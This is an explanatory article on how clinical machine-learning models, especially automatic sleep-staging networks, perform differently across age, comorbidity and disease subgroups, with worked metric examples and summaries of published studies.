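# Subgroup performance gaps in clinical machine learning: age, comorbidity and disease

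## What a subgroup gap is and the scores that reveal it

Clinical machine learning uses models trained on patient data for medical tasks such as reading chest X-rays, warning of dangerous infections or sorting a night's sleep into stages. Developers usually report a model's performance as a single number, averaged over a test set of patients for whom they already know the right answer. This average can hide large differences between groups of patients. A model that is 95% accurate in 90 younger patients and 65% accurate in 10 older ones has an average accuracy of 92%, but a clinic that treats mostly older people will get accuracy much closer to 65%.

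Stratified evaluation brings such differences into view. The testers score the model separately in each subgroup, meaning the patients in the test set who share a recorded feature such as an age band or a diagnosis. A subgroup gap is then a simple subtraction:

gap = score in the comparison group − score in the subgroup

The size of the gap depends on both the subgroup and the comparison group. In the example above, the older patients trail the younger ones by 30 points but trail the overall average by only 27, because they are part of that average. If they made up half of the test set, the average would drop to 80% and the gap to it would shrink to 15 points, even though the model itself would not have changed.

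The same thing happens with real patients. Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, tested a sleep model on recordings from a Danish sleep clinic. They measured its agreement with a human expert using κ (kappa), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median κ was 0.75 in controls, 0.64 in people with both Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder, a condition in which people act out their dreams, and 0.59 in people with Parkinson's who did not have that disorder. The gap for Parkinson's patients without the disorder is therefore 0.16 against the controls and 0.05 against the other Parkinson's patients. The controls were sleep-clinic patients without neurodegenerative disease who were younger and had fewer breathing interruptions than the Parkinson's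 patients, so differences in age or breathing may explain some of the 0.16 gap.

### Sleep staging

Much of the best evidence on subgroup gaps comes from sleep medicine. A person with a suspected sleep disorder spends a night undergoing polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and heart rhythm. A trained scorer then goes through the recording in 30-second windows, called epochs, and labels each one wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. N1 is the drowsy transition into sleep. N2 is lighter sleep that makes up about half of an adult's night and includes short bursts of fast brain activity called spindles. N3 is deep sleep, with large slow waves. In REM sleep, the muscles go slack and dreams are vivid. According to *Sleep Stage Scoring*, these labels date from 2007, when the American Academy of Sleep Medicine replaced a 1968 manual and merged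 two grades of deep sleep into N3.

A night's recording yields about 1,000 sleep-stage labels. Doctors seldom look at them one by one and instead use summary measures: total sleep time, minutes of deep sleep, the number of awakenings, and REM latency, the time from falling asleep to the first REM epoch. In the 339 research recordings that Strøm and colleagues used, the human labels gave on average 396 minutes of sleep, a REM latency of 124 minutes and 146 stage changes.

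A model can label nearly every epoch correctly and still get a summary measure badly wrong. If a patient's first real REM epoch comes 120 minutes after sleep onset and the model's only error in 1,000 epochs is labeling one at minute 40 as REM, its REM latency is off by 80 minutes. A model can also get a summary measure right despite many wrong labels. One whose only errors are labeling 50 wake epochs as sleep and 50 sleep epochs as wake gets total sleep time exactly right.

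This field is good for studying gaps for two reasons. First, humans label every half minute of a recording, so testers can work out a score for each patient, whereas a model that predicts one yes-or-no outcome per patient can only be scored over a group. Second, sleep clinics routinely record age and the apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI), the number of breathing interruptions per hour of sleep, with thresholds of 5, 15 and 30 for mild, moderate and severe sleep apnoea. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) had 8,410 recordings from a Bern hospital, 6,633 of which came with age, sex, AHI and a count of limb movements. Age and AHI had a correlation of 0.30 in those patients, so comparing old patients with young ones also partly compares more apnoea with less.

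### Scores, and what moves them

For a detector that labels each epoch as either wake or sleep, sensitivity is the share of true wake epochs that it labels wake, and specificity is the share of true sleep epochs that it labels sleep. Neither depends on how much of the night the patient spends awake.

Cohen's kappa does depend on it. κ starts from the observed agreement A, the share of epochs on which model and human give the same label, and takes out the agreement E that chance alone would produce. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, explain the correction with two coins: flip both at once and they will match about half the time, with no skill involved. The formula is

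κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the share of epochs that the human gives a label multiplied by the share that the model gives the same label, summed over all the labels.

Now suppose the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 and is run on two patients with 1,000 epochs each. One patient is awake for half of the recording and the other for a tenth of it.

| | Awake 50% of the time | Awake 10% of the time |
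|---|---|---|
| Wake epochs labelled wake | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Sleep epochs labelled sleep | 450 of 500 | 810 of 900 |
| Observed agreement A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement E | 0.50 | 0.756 |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.59 |

In the second patient, the human labels 10% of epochs wake and the detector labels 18% wake (9% correctly and 9% wrongly), so E = 0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.756 and κ = 0.144 / 0.244 ≈ 0.59. Comparing two patient groups like these by κ alone would show a gap of 0.21, even though the detector works equally well in both.

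The effect can also hide a real gap. People who sleep badly are awake for more of the night, which raises κ. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both drop to 0.85 in a patient who is awake 30% of the time. κ is then about 0.66, higher than the 0.59 for the sound sleeper, even though the detector performs worse.

Kowalska and colleagues showed this effect in the gradings that two veterinary eye specialists gave to the left eyes of 60 dogs. The specialists agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but κ was only 0.18 because nearly every dog fell into the same category. When the team redistributed the 53 agreed cases almost evenly between the categories, κ rose to 0.77. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, computed κ for raters with fixed sensitivity and specificity and found that the distortion was evident once one outcome made up more than 60% of cases.

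Researchers disagree about how much this should count against κ. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, found unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher κ, and they argue against using it to compare classifiers. Kowalska and colleagues would keep it and report the agreement for each category alongside it. The usual defence of κ, which Delgado and Tibau discuss, is that rival classifiers face the same test cases and so the same balance of classes. This holds when two models run on the same patients, but not for subgroup gaps, where one model runs on two groups whose nights have a different mix of sleep stages. A κ gap therefore can't be read as a loss of accuracy without the per-stage results.

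The other common score in sleep staging is macro-F1. For a single stage,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the five stages. Rare stages thus count as much as common ones, which is useful, since a model could otherwise do well by getting N2 right and little else. But F1 also moves with the mix of stages. In the table's second patient, half of the detector's 180 wake labels are wrong, and macro-F1 over the two labels falls from 0.90 to 0.79. Hard stages weigh heavily too. SOMNUS, the combined model that Dei Rossi and colleagues built from three network designs, averaged an F1 of 0.89 for REM but 0.49 for N1 across 17 datasets of the kind it had trained on. A group's macro-F1 can therefore drop because of N1 alone.

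Models that output a risk instead of a label need other measures. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It does not depend on how common the condition is, but it does shift with case mix, the way disease, severity and risk are spread over a group. Calibration measures how well predicted risks match outcomes, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have the outcome. A model can rank a subgroup's patients perfectly while predicting half the true risk for each of them, and AUROC would show no gap.

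### One score per night, or one score for all nights

Testers can compute κ or F1 for each patient's night and average the results, or pool the epochs of all patients and compute a single score. The two methods often give different scores, and the difference matters most for patients with unusual nights.

Suppose a model detects deep sleep (N3) in two patients. The first has 200 N3 epochs, and the model finds 180 of them with 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. The second has 10 N3 epochs, and the model finds 2 with 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.29. The average F1 per night is 0.59. When the epochs are pooled, the model has 182 hits, 22 false alarms and 28 misses, for an F1 of 0.88. The patient with little deep sleep barely affects the pooled score. Older people tend to have less deep sleep, so pooling is liable to overstate a model's performance in the groups where a gap is likely.

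Dei Rossi and colleagues computed both scores for SOMNUS. On MESA, a collection of recordings from adults aged 45 to 84, its macro-F1 was 75.2% per recording and 79% pooled. Both scores were the same on MrOS, a collection from men over 65. A four-point difference between two papers may therefore come entirely from how they computed the score. The team considers the score per recording more appropriate for clinical purposes and gives the pooled one for comparison with earlier work. Other studies pool by default. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, for example, combines the epochs of all its subjects before computing κ. Strøm and colleagues score per night and warn that their results are not directly comparable with the pooled ones that their model's original developers published.

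Scoring per night also shows the spread between patients, and so how far chance could account for a gap. In the 339 research recordings of Strøm and colleagues, κ for the unadapted model averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With that spread, an average over 25 patients has a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of nearly 0.03. A gap of 0.03 between groups of 25 therefore can't be distinguished from chance.

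### Why a group can differ from the training data

Most explanations attribute a gap to cohort shift, which is any difference in patients, equipment or labelling between a model's training and test data. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) divided cohort shift into five kinds and asked how each could be corrected. They developed the scheme for scans, but it applies to sleep recordings with little change.

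| What differs | Name in Castro and colleagues | A sleep staging example | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients | Population shift | Training on adults of 40, testing on adults of 80 | Training data that cover the new patients |
| How common each outcome is | Prevalence shift | Less deep sleep in the test group | Reweighting, if the new frequencies are known |
| The equipment | Acquisition shift | Other electrodes or amplifiers | Standardising the signals |
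| Labelling habits | Annotation shift | Another clinic's rules for scoring REM | Relabelling; no clean technical fix |
| How the condition shows itself | Manifestation shift | Wakefulness with slowed brain waves in Parkinson's disease | Nothing, without strong assumptions |

Several of these can occur in a single group of patients. According to Strøm and colleagues, Parkinson's disease slows the brain waves of wakefulness, weakens or removes the spindles that identify N2, and makes eye movements in REM sparser or atypical. Some patients never lose their muscle tone in REM, so scorers cannot apply the standard rules to them, and specialist centres have adopted modified criteria that vary between sites. A low score in such a group reflects both changed brain signals and changed labelling, and stratified evaluation cannot separate the two.

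Labelling habits are a particular concern in sleep staging because scorers assign stages by looking at the trace. Castro and colleagues point out, about tumours outlined by hand on brain scans, that a model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the annotators' way of working rather than the underlying truth. A sleep model trained in one clinic therefore learns, among other things, how that clinic scores.

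### The human agreement ceiling

Human scorers disagree with each other, which limits how high a model's measured agreement can meaningfully go. If two experts agree on a night's sleep recording with a κ of 0.76, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.76 does as well as the other expert. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* explicitly treats agreement between experts as the upper bound for automatic scoring.

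The usual figure for agreement between human scorers is the same 0.76 that Strøm and colleagues cite for healthy adults. *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 studies of manual scoring and also got 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The analysis left out children but collected data on patients' underlying diseases, so the figure may not describe only healthy adults. By stage, κ was 0.70 for wake, 0.69 for REM, 0.57 for both N2 and N3, and only 0.24 for N1, so a model with a poor N1 score is often doing badly on a stage that people also score inconsistently.

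The ceiling set by human agreement is lower in some groups of patients. For Parkinson's disease, Strøm and colleagues cite a human κ of about 0.61 from the largest study. This is 0.15 below 0.76, a gap in agreement between human experts that exists even without a model. The 0.15 is a rough figure because the two values come from different studies with different scorers, and κ between humans, like κ for a model, changes with the mix of stages.

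Agreement also depends a great deal on who does the scoring. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, three raters reached a κ of 0.93 over all stages (in a version of the score for more than two raters), with 0.94 in normal sleepers, 0.97 in people with insomnia and 0.93 in mild sleep apnoea. Their κ for N1 was 0.87, against 0.24 in the meta-analysis. At the other extreme, *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) describes a programme in which more than 2,500 scorers labelled the same 1,800 epochs and the majority's label was the standard. The ceiling for a given test is the agreement among the people who labelled it, so a figure from other scorers is only a substitute.

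A model can score above the 0.76 ceiling when it is measured against a consensus, because that ceiling applies to agreement with one human. Dei Rossi and colleagues used recordings that five experts had each scored independently, and built a consensus label by majority vote. Against the consensus, the experts averaged a κ of 0.80 in healthy volunteers and 0.77 in patients with sleep apnoea, while the SOMNUS model reached 0.89 and 0.85. The comparison was slightly uneven, because each expert was compared with the consensus of the other four, and the model with the consensus of the four most reliable. Still, the result makes sense, because a vote cancels out some of each scorer's quirks, and training a model on the work of many scorers averages over quirks too.

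### Adapting a model, and how much of a gap that closes

The standard way to improve a model's scores for a low-scoring group is fine-tuning, the most common form of transfer learning. Researchers take a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, and continue training it on a smaller set of patients from the target group. The model keeps most of what it learned about sleep in general while its weights adjust to the new patients, which takes far less data than training from scratch. Strøm and colleagues pretrained on 19,236 recordings and fine-tuned on 339.

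Whether transfer works depends on the kind of shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes transfer as often effective when the inputs change but the link between input and label stays the same, because the basic features of the signal carry over. Where labelling habits differ, fine-tuning may well raise the score by teaching the model the new clinic's habits, which does little for patients elsewhere. Testing at a hold-out site, a clinic whose data the developers used for neither training nor fine-tuning, guards against being misled by the higher score.

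People often run together two claims about the outcome: that the group's score rose, and that its gap to the comparison group narrowed. On the hold-out site of Strøm and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the mean κ from 0.60 to 0.64. That is a real gain. But the average covers controls and patients alike, and after the fine-tuning the controls stood at a median of 0.75 while the three patient groups stood between 0.59 and 0.65. Whether the gap had narrowed is a separate question, and an answer takes four numbers: the score of each group before and after. From those,

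share of gap closed = 1 − (gap after / gap before)

Some invented scores show how differently the same kind of headline can turn out.

| | Comparison group | Subgroup | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0% |
| Subgroup rises more | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 40% |
| Comparison group falls | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 30% |

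In the top row, the subgroup's patients are better off even though the gap is unchanged. In the bottom row, the gap has closed by nearly a third without any patients benefiting, so the share is of little use without the underlying scores. A negative share means that the gap widened. The share is also unstable when the starting gap is small. If the gap starts at 0.02, a random change of 0.01 in one group's score can make the gap appear to have shrunk or grown by half.

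Agreement between human experts also limits how much of a subgroup gap can be closed. Suppose a model scores 0.20 lower in Parkinson's patients than in healthy adults, and agreement between experts is 0.15 lower in those patients. Better training could then perhaps close only 0.05 of the gap, so an adaptation that closes 25% of it may have done as much as the labels allow.

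## Sleep staging models trained on one age group and tested on another

Researchers can measure how much of a gap comes from the training data by changing that data and keeping the test patients the same. Baumert, Hartmann and Phan (2023) did this with age in *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old*. They pooled 7,777 overnight recordings from six research studies: 1,232 children aged 4 to 10, 3,757 adults aged 16 to 74, and 2,788 older adults aged 75 to 96 (mean age 80.7). They then trained one version of a neural network, XSleepNet2, on each age group and a fourth on all three together. To test a version on an age group it had trained on, they split the group into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated.

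### How sleep changes with age

The human labels for these recordings show how different the three groups' nights are.

| | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 7.0 | 56.9 | 80.7 |
| Total sleep (minutes) | 451 | 375 | 345 |
| Awake after first falling asleep (minutes) | 43 | 84 | 118 |
| N2, share of sleep | 41.7% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| N3, share of sleep | 32.0% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
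| REM, share of sleep | 18.3% | 19.6% | 18.5% |

Deep sleep (N3) changes most with age, averaging roughly 144 minutes in the children and 44 in the older adults. Most of that difference is between the children and the adults, whose mean age was 57, so the adults' nights look much more like those of the 80-year-olds than those of the children.

Phan, Mertins and Baumert (2021) note in *Pediatric Automatic Sleep Staging* that children's brain waves are larger in amplitude than adults', and that the rhythm at the back of the head during restful waking is slower in children than in adults, where it is called alpha. Children also move more in their sleep, which degrades the recording. Kozhemiako (2024) found consistent age trends in two datasets with a total of 4,013 children, one from a clinical trial and one from a hospital, so these developmental changes don't depend on one clinic's methods.

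The slow waves that define N3 get smaller in old age, so the measured loss of deep sleep is partly a product of the scoring rule. Scorers label an epoch N3 if slow waves at least 75 microvolts tall fill at least a fifth of it. An older person's epoch may be full of slow waves smaller than that, and the scorer then has to label it N2. Davidson, Sharman and colleagues (2025), in *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?*, trace the rule to early work on 26 men and 7 women, most of them in their twenties. They reanalysed the nights of 2,913 people aged 40 to 80. By the human labels, N3 declined with age in men and increased in women. When they measured the power of the slow waves instead of their height, it declined in both. A staging model trained on human labels learns the 75-microvolt rule, and more of older people's epochs are likely to be close to that threshold.

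### Ten points lost in children

Baumert and colleagues reported overall accuracy, the share of epochs on which the model and human agreed, for two of the three age groups. They did not report results for adults as a test group or for two other combinations of training and test groups.

| Trained on | Tested on children | Tested on older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.9% | not reported |
| Adults | 78.9% | 88.1% |
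| Older adults | not reported | 88.4% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 88.1% |

Models trained on adults scored 10 points lower on children than models trained on children, but only 0.3 points lower on older adults than models trained on older adults. DeepSleepNet, an older network, showed the same pattern at slightly lower accuracy.

In children, the adult-trained version had trouble mainly at the border between waking and sleep. It correctly labelled 71.3% of their wake epochs, compared with over 90% for the child-trained version, and 21.7% of their N1 epochs, compared with 66.6%. It correctly labelled 95.0% of their REM epochs, but partly because it overused the REM label. Children's slower waking rhythm would explain some of these errors, since a model trained only on adults has no examples of it.

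Adding children to the adult training data cut the gap between older adults and children from 9.2 points to 0.6. The older adults' score stayed at 88.1%, so the gap narrowed because the model improved on children. Baumert and colleagues concluded that one model trained on a broad range of ages is preferable to a separate model for each age group.

Despite the 88% overall accuracy in older adults, even the version trained on that age group found only 60 to 65% of their N3 (deep sleep) epochs, against 87 to 92% in children. Overall accuracy is barely affected because N3 takes up about 7% of an older adult's recording, so a model can miss 40% of it and lose less than three points. The older adults were also awake for 45% of the recording, compared with 20% for the children, and wake is easy to classify, with every version getting more than 90% of their wake epochs right. Older adults therefore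 have a negligible gap in overall accuracy but a large one in detecting deep sleep, which changing the training group did little to reduce.

### Errors in one patient's results

Baumert and colleagues also compared the night's summary measures with the human scorer's for each patient. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the human value, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| | Children, child-trained | Children, adult-trained | Older adults, trained on older adults | Older adults, adult-trained |
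|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 0 (−1 to 1) | +2 (1 to 5) | 0 (−3 to 4) | +1 (−3 to 4) |
| N3 share | −3 (−14 to 9) | +8 (−7 to 28) | −25 (−63 to 12) | −21 (−56 to 21) |
| REM share | +3 (−5 to 13) | +35 (15 to 67) | 0 (−8 to 11) | +2 (−7 to 12) |
| Time awake after falling asleep | 0 (−11 to 11) | −33 (−55 to −13) | 0 (−10 to 11) | −2 (−12 to 9) |
| REM latency | 0 (−18 to 0) | −72 (−92 to −4) | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) |

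Total sleep time is nearly right for every version of the model, including the one that misclassified about a fifth of the children's epochs. REM latency is far too short for the adult-trained version. For a child with the group's average latency of 224 minutes, the median error would give a reading of about 64 minutes, and for a quarter of the children the reading was at least 92% too short. A few false REM epochs early in the night are enough to cause errors this large.

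In older adults, the problem is N3 (deep sleep). For a quarter of them, the model trained on their own age group estimated a share of deep sleep at least 62% below the human scorer's. Percentages exaggerate the error because many older people have little deep sleep, so missing 6 minutes out of 10 counts as −60%. But the estimates would still mislead a doctor who wants to know whether a patient gets any deep sleep.

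Some patients had errors above 100% whichever version scored them, and the two networks had similar error patterns, so certain recordings may be hard for any model of this kind. Huy Phan, one of the three researchers, said in the University of Adelaide's *AI-collected data could compromise childhood sleep disorder diagnoses* (2023) that even with children in the training data, current systems "don't work equally well in all patients". The team proposed that models output a measure of their uncertainty, so that a technician knows which nights to rescore. Dei Rossi and colleagues later found, in another population, that their models underestimated time awake in children and overestimated it in older adults.

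### What swapping the training group isolates

The 10-point drop in accuracy comes from the training data, because the network, test recordings and human labels are the same in every row of the accuracy table. Difficulty in scoring children, their mix of sleep stages and disagreement between human experts can't explain the drop, since they would affect both versions. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because there were three times as many adults as children.

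But the training groups differed in more than age. Of the 1,232 children, 1,214 came from a single study, the Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial (CHAT). The child-trained version was trained on data from that trial's equipment and scorers, while the children, equipment and scorers were all new to the adult-trained version. Castro and colleagues call these changes population shift, acquisition shift and annotation shift. Of the 2,788 older adults, 2,336 came from studies that also supplied recordings to the adult group, so the adult-trained version had been trained on data from most of the same equipment and scorers. The 0.3-point loss may reflect shared studies as much as similar brains.

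*U-Sleep's resilience to AASM guidelines* (Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much a change of study can lower performance by itself. One version of U-Sleep, a staging network designed to accept recordings from almost any electrode setup, trained on a collection of public studies, including CHAT. Another trained only on a sleep registry from Bern's university hospital, whose patients ranged in age from 0 to 91. The Bern version's macro-F1 was lower than the other version's by 9.2 points on CHAT's children, 9.7 points on MrOS, whose men had a mean age of 76, and 10.2 points on a study of women with a mean age of 83. These are macro-F1 points, so they are only loosely comparable with Baumert's 10 accuracy points. Still, unfamiliar studies lowered the Bern version's score about as much in old people as in children, even though it had trained on patients of all ages.

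In *Pediatric SleepNet* (Tripathi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), however, training on children from elsewhere was good enough for CHAT. They trained a model on 9,150 recordings from Boston Children's Hospital and none from CHAT. Its κ on CHAT was above 0.69, comparable to its result on Boston's own patients. Tripathi and colleagues didn't train a matching model on Boston adults, so it remains unknown how much of Baumert's 10-point gap comes from age and how much from differences between studies.

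### Younger children

Baumert's experiment is now history in two respects. Its networks are several years old, and it left out everyone under four, the ages at which later work has found the largest gaps. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues on 3,804 recordings, mean κ rose from 0.49 in babies under six months to 0.72 in patients over 12. Their model significantly outscored U-Sleep and another system whose training data came mostly from adults, and its advantage was in the early years. (Those two systems were also new to the Boston hospital, so the comparison has the same weakness as Baumert's.)

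Contrary to the advice to train one model for all ages, Tripathi and colleagues trained a base model on patients over one year old, then fine-tuned separate copies for babies of 6 to 12 months and for those under 6 months. They reasoned that brain waves change so fast in infancy that fitting all ages together can make a model worse. Baumert and colleagues had themselves warned that their result might not extend to very young children. Human scorers also agree less about infants, so part of the low κ in babies reflects a lower limit on the agreement a model can reach. When Tripathi and colleagues merged N1, N2 and N3 into one category, κ in the youngest group rose to 0.66.

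None of this has reached clinical use for children under 2. Ahmed, Taytard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence in sleep diagnostics for children under 2 years of age* and found no AI tool validated for independent diagnosis in that age group. The three commercial scoring systems they looked at all exclude these children.

### Separate models for younger and older adults

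If older people's sleep is different, a model trained only on older people might serve them better. *Age-integrated artificial intelligence framework for sleep stage classification and obstructive sleep apnea* (2023) tried this on 139 patients of a hospital in Seoul, 97 of whom had sleep apnoea. The researchers trained one model on patients aged 18 to 45, one on patients aged 46 to 65, and a general model on both. All the patients came from the same hospital, which removes the problem of mixed studies. The models were simple classifiers working from 48 measures of brain-wave power per epoch. With the type of classifier called a support vector machine, the F1 scores were:

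| Trained on | Tested on ages 18–45 | Tested on ages 46–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–45 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Ages 46–65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The model trained on older people did not score higher on older patients than the model trained on younger people (0.67 against 0.68). The paper correctly stresses that each model did better on its own age group than on the other, but the comparison that matters to older patients is how the two models perform on them.

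The shortage of deep sleep (N3) in older patients may explain the result. They averaged 17 epochs of N3 a night, less than nine minutes, so the older-only model had very few examples to learn from, and its F1 for N3 was 0.30. The general model scored 0.56, but it was tested on both age groups, which made the task easier. Younger patients' brain waves also resembled each other more than older patients' did, which would make older patients harder to learn from at any sample size. The study is small, and its oldest patients were 65, an age that Baumert would have grouped with ordinary adults.

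Fiorillo and colleagues ran a much larger version of the test. They took the U-Sleep model trained on public studies and fine-tuned it on the Bern registry in several ways. One was a single shared model. Another was seven separate models, one for each age group. In a third, all ages shared most of the network, but each age group had its own scaling parameters, so the model in effect knew the patient's age group. These are the macro-F1 scores, in percent:

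| Age group | One shared model | Seven separate models | Shared model given the age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 74.9 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| Children | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Adolescents | 82.7 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Young adults | 80.8 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| Middle-aged adults | 80.4 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Elderly | 75.7 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Oldest | 75.2 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Neither separate models nor information about age significantly improved performance in any group. Fiorillo and colleagues concluded that a network like U-Sleep can handle different ages at once without being given the patient's age. As an exception, they noted that a model fine-tuned only on adults was less accurate on REM sleep in small children, which fits Baumert's result.

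The shared model still scored almost five points lower in the elderly than in the middle-aged. The gap remained even though the training data included elderly patients and the model could be given their age. Some of it may come from macro-F1 itself, because the metric weights every sleep stage equally and older patients have so little N3. Dei Rossi and colleagues later tested several network designs on the same Bern registry and found similar age trends in the errors of all of them.

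### A monitor reported to work equally well at all ages

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What radio waves tell us about sleep!*, built a bedside device that bounces weak radio waves off a sleeping person, extracts the breathing pattern and infers sleep stages from it. They called its performance "equitable" across race, sex and age, with an average accuracy gap between age groups of 1.65 points. That average hides some of the difference. In the 849 patients from a Boston sleep clinic whom the team measured by radio, the scores were:

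| Age | Patients | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 202 | 81.5% | 0.709 |
| 40 to 59 | 287 | 81.0% | 0.693 |
| 60 and over | 360 | 79.2% | 0.655 |

He and colleagues averaged the gaps between the three pairs of age groups, which gives about 1.5 points, but the youngest and oldest groups are 2.3 points apart. The κ gap between those two groups is 0.054, more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap is small by the standards of this field and can defensibly be called negligible, but not absent. The team retrained the model's last layers with extra weight on Black participants to make it fairer, but made no such adjustment for age. A separate network, trained on people aged 40 and over to stage sleep from heart and breathing signals, was also less accurate for older people in every sleep stage.

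He and colleagues suggest that the problem is in the labels, because brain waves are less reliable in older people and the human scoring used as the standard is therefore less certain. If so, the monitor may be doing about as well as the labels allow. The 75-microvolt rule partly supports this explanation.

Later evidence suggests that weaker brain waves also make the task itself harder. *AISleep* (2025) describes a staging method that learns without labelled recordings. It groups a night's epochs by their brain-wave patterns and names the groups using the features in the official scoring manual. Its accuracy still fell with age across 153 recordings (a correlation of −0.47), and a shortage of older people in the training data can't be the cause because the method has no training set. *AISleep* traces the decline to the features the method depends on, above all the spindles, which stood out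 less from the rest of the night as people got older (a correlation of −0.72). The method's accuracy is measured against human labels, so uncertain labels could also account for part of the decline.

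## Age and sleep apnoea measured together in 6,633 clinic patients

The experiments with age groups did not separate the effect of old age from that of sleep apnoea, which often accompanies it. Separating the two requires a large set of patients with a known age and AHI, and a method that can estimate both effects together.

### Sorting patients by severity

An earlier study, published in 2020 by a Finnish and Australian team, used a simpler method on 891 patients whom a Brisbane hospital had tested for suspected sleep apnoea. The researchers sorted the patients by AHI into four groups and trained a separate copy of their network on each group, using one brain-wave channel. They tested each copy on patients from the same group who were not used in training.

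| | No apnoea | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| κ | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Wake, share of recording | 28% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| N1, share of recording | 6% | 7% | 9% | 15% |

Most of the eight-point drop in accuracy comes between moderate and severe apnoea. A lack of apnoea patients in the training data can't explain the drop, because the copy of the model tested on severe patients had trained only on severe patients.

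The mix of sleep stages explains a good part of the drop in performance in severe apnoea. Apnoea breaks up sleep, so patients pass through N1 more often, and N1 is the stage that both models and humans label worst. The network recognised 47% of N1 epochs in patients with severe apnoea, against 28% in those without apnoea. But the severe group had so much more N1 that missed N1 epochs rose from 4% of the recording to nearly 8%, which is almost half of the total drop.

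*Automatic sleep scoring for real-time monitoring and stimulation* (2026) reports that a newer system is still notably less accurate in people with sleep apnoea than in healthy participants.

Grouping patients by severity can't separate the effect of apnoea from the effects of traits that accompany it, such as age and sex. In the Bern registry, Dei Rossi and colleagues found that the women were on average 4.1 years younger than the men and had 8.6 fewer breathing interruptions per hour. A model's score on patients with severe apnoea therefore partly reflects its performance on older men. Splitting the patients into seven age bands, four severity grades and two sexes would make 56 groups, and some of them, such as young women with severe apnoea, would be nearly empty.

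### A regression on the score and its spread

Dei Rossi and colleagues instead fitted a single statistical model to all 6,633 Bern recordings with complete data. They had trained three kinds of network on 17 datasets from the National Sleep Research Resource, a public US repository. U-Sleep uses only convolutions, which are filters that slide along the signal. DeepResNet adds a recurrent part, which carries information from one epoch to the next. SleepTransformer uses attention, which weighs each epoch in a 17-minute stretch against the others. SOMNUS combines all of these networks by averaging their stage probabilities. None of them was trained on Bern patients. SOMNUS had a mean macro-F1 of 71.6% on the whole registry, compared with 77.5% on datasets of the kind it was trained on.

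The statistical method is GAMLSS (generalised additive models for location, scale and shape). Ordinary regression uses patients' features to predict an average, and GAMLSS also uses them to predict how widely individual patients scatter around that average.

The team assumed that the macro-F1 scores of patients of a given kind follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. Its centre is μ and its spread is σ. For SOMNUS, the centre comes from

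ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = 1.12 + f(age) − 0.06 × male − 0.05 × (AHI / 10) − 0.02 × (PLMI / 10)

Here "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, PLMI is the number of periodic limb movements per hour, and f(age) is a smooth curve set to zero at age 50. The logarithm on the left keeps μ between 0 and 1 whatever the patient's values. If η is the right-hand side, μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) converts it back to a score. A similar equation gives σ. A variable stays in either equation only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra term.

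The regression uses AHI and PLMI divided by 10, which isn't noted in the table of coefficients. For a man of 50 with an AHI of 30 and a PLMI of 10, η is 1.12 − 0.06 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.89 and the expected macro-F1 is 0.709. Without the division, the same coefficients would give a macro-F1 of 0.35.

The table applies the equations to four patients aged 50. Dei Rossi and colleagues calculated the expected scores in the top row and for the man with an AHI of 30, and the other scores come from the same calculation. The last column uses the standard formula for this distribution, σ × √(μ(1 − μ)).

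| Patient aged 50 | Expected macro-F1 | Standard deviation between such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, AHI 0, PLMI 0 | 75.4% | 7.8 points |
| Woman, AHI 30, PLMI 0 | 72.5% | 8.1 points |
| Man, AHI 30, PLMI 10 | 70.9% | 8.7 points |
| Man, AHI 60, PLMI 20 | 67.3% | 9.1 points |

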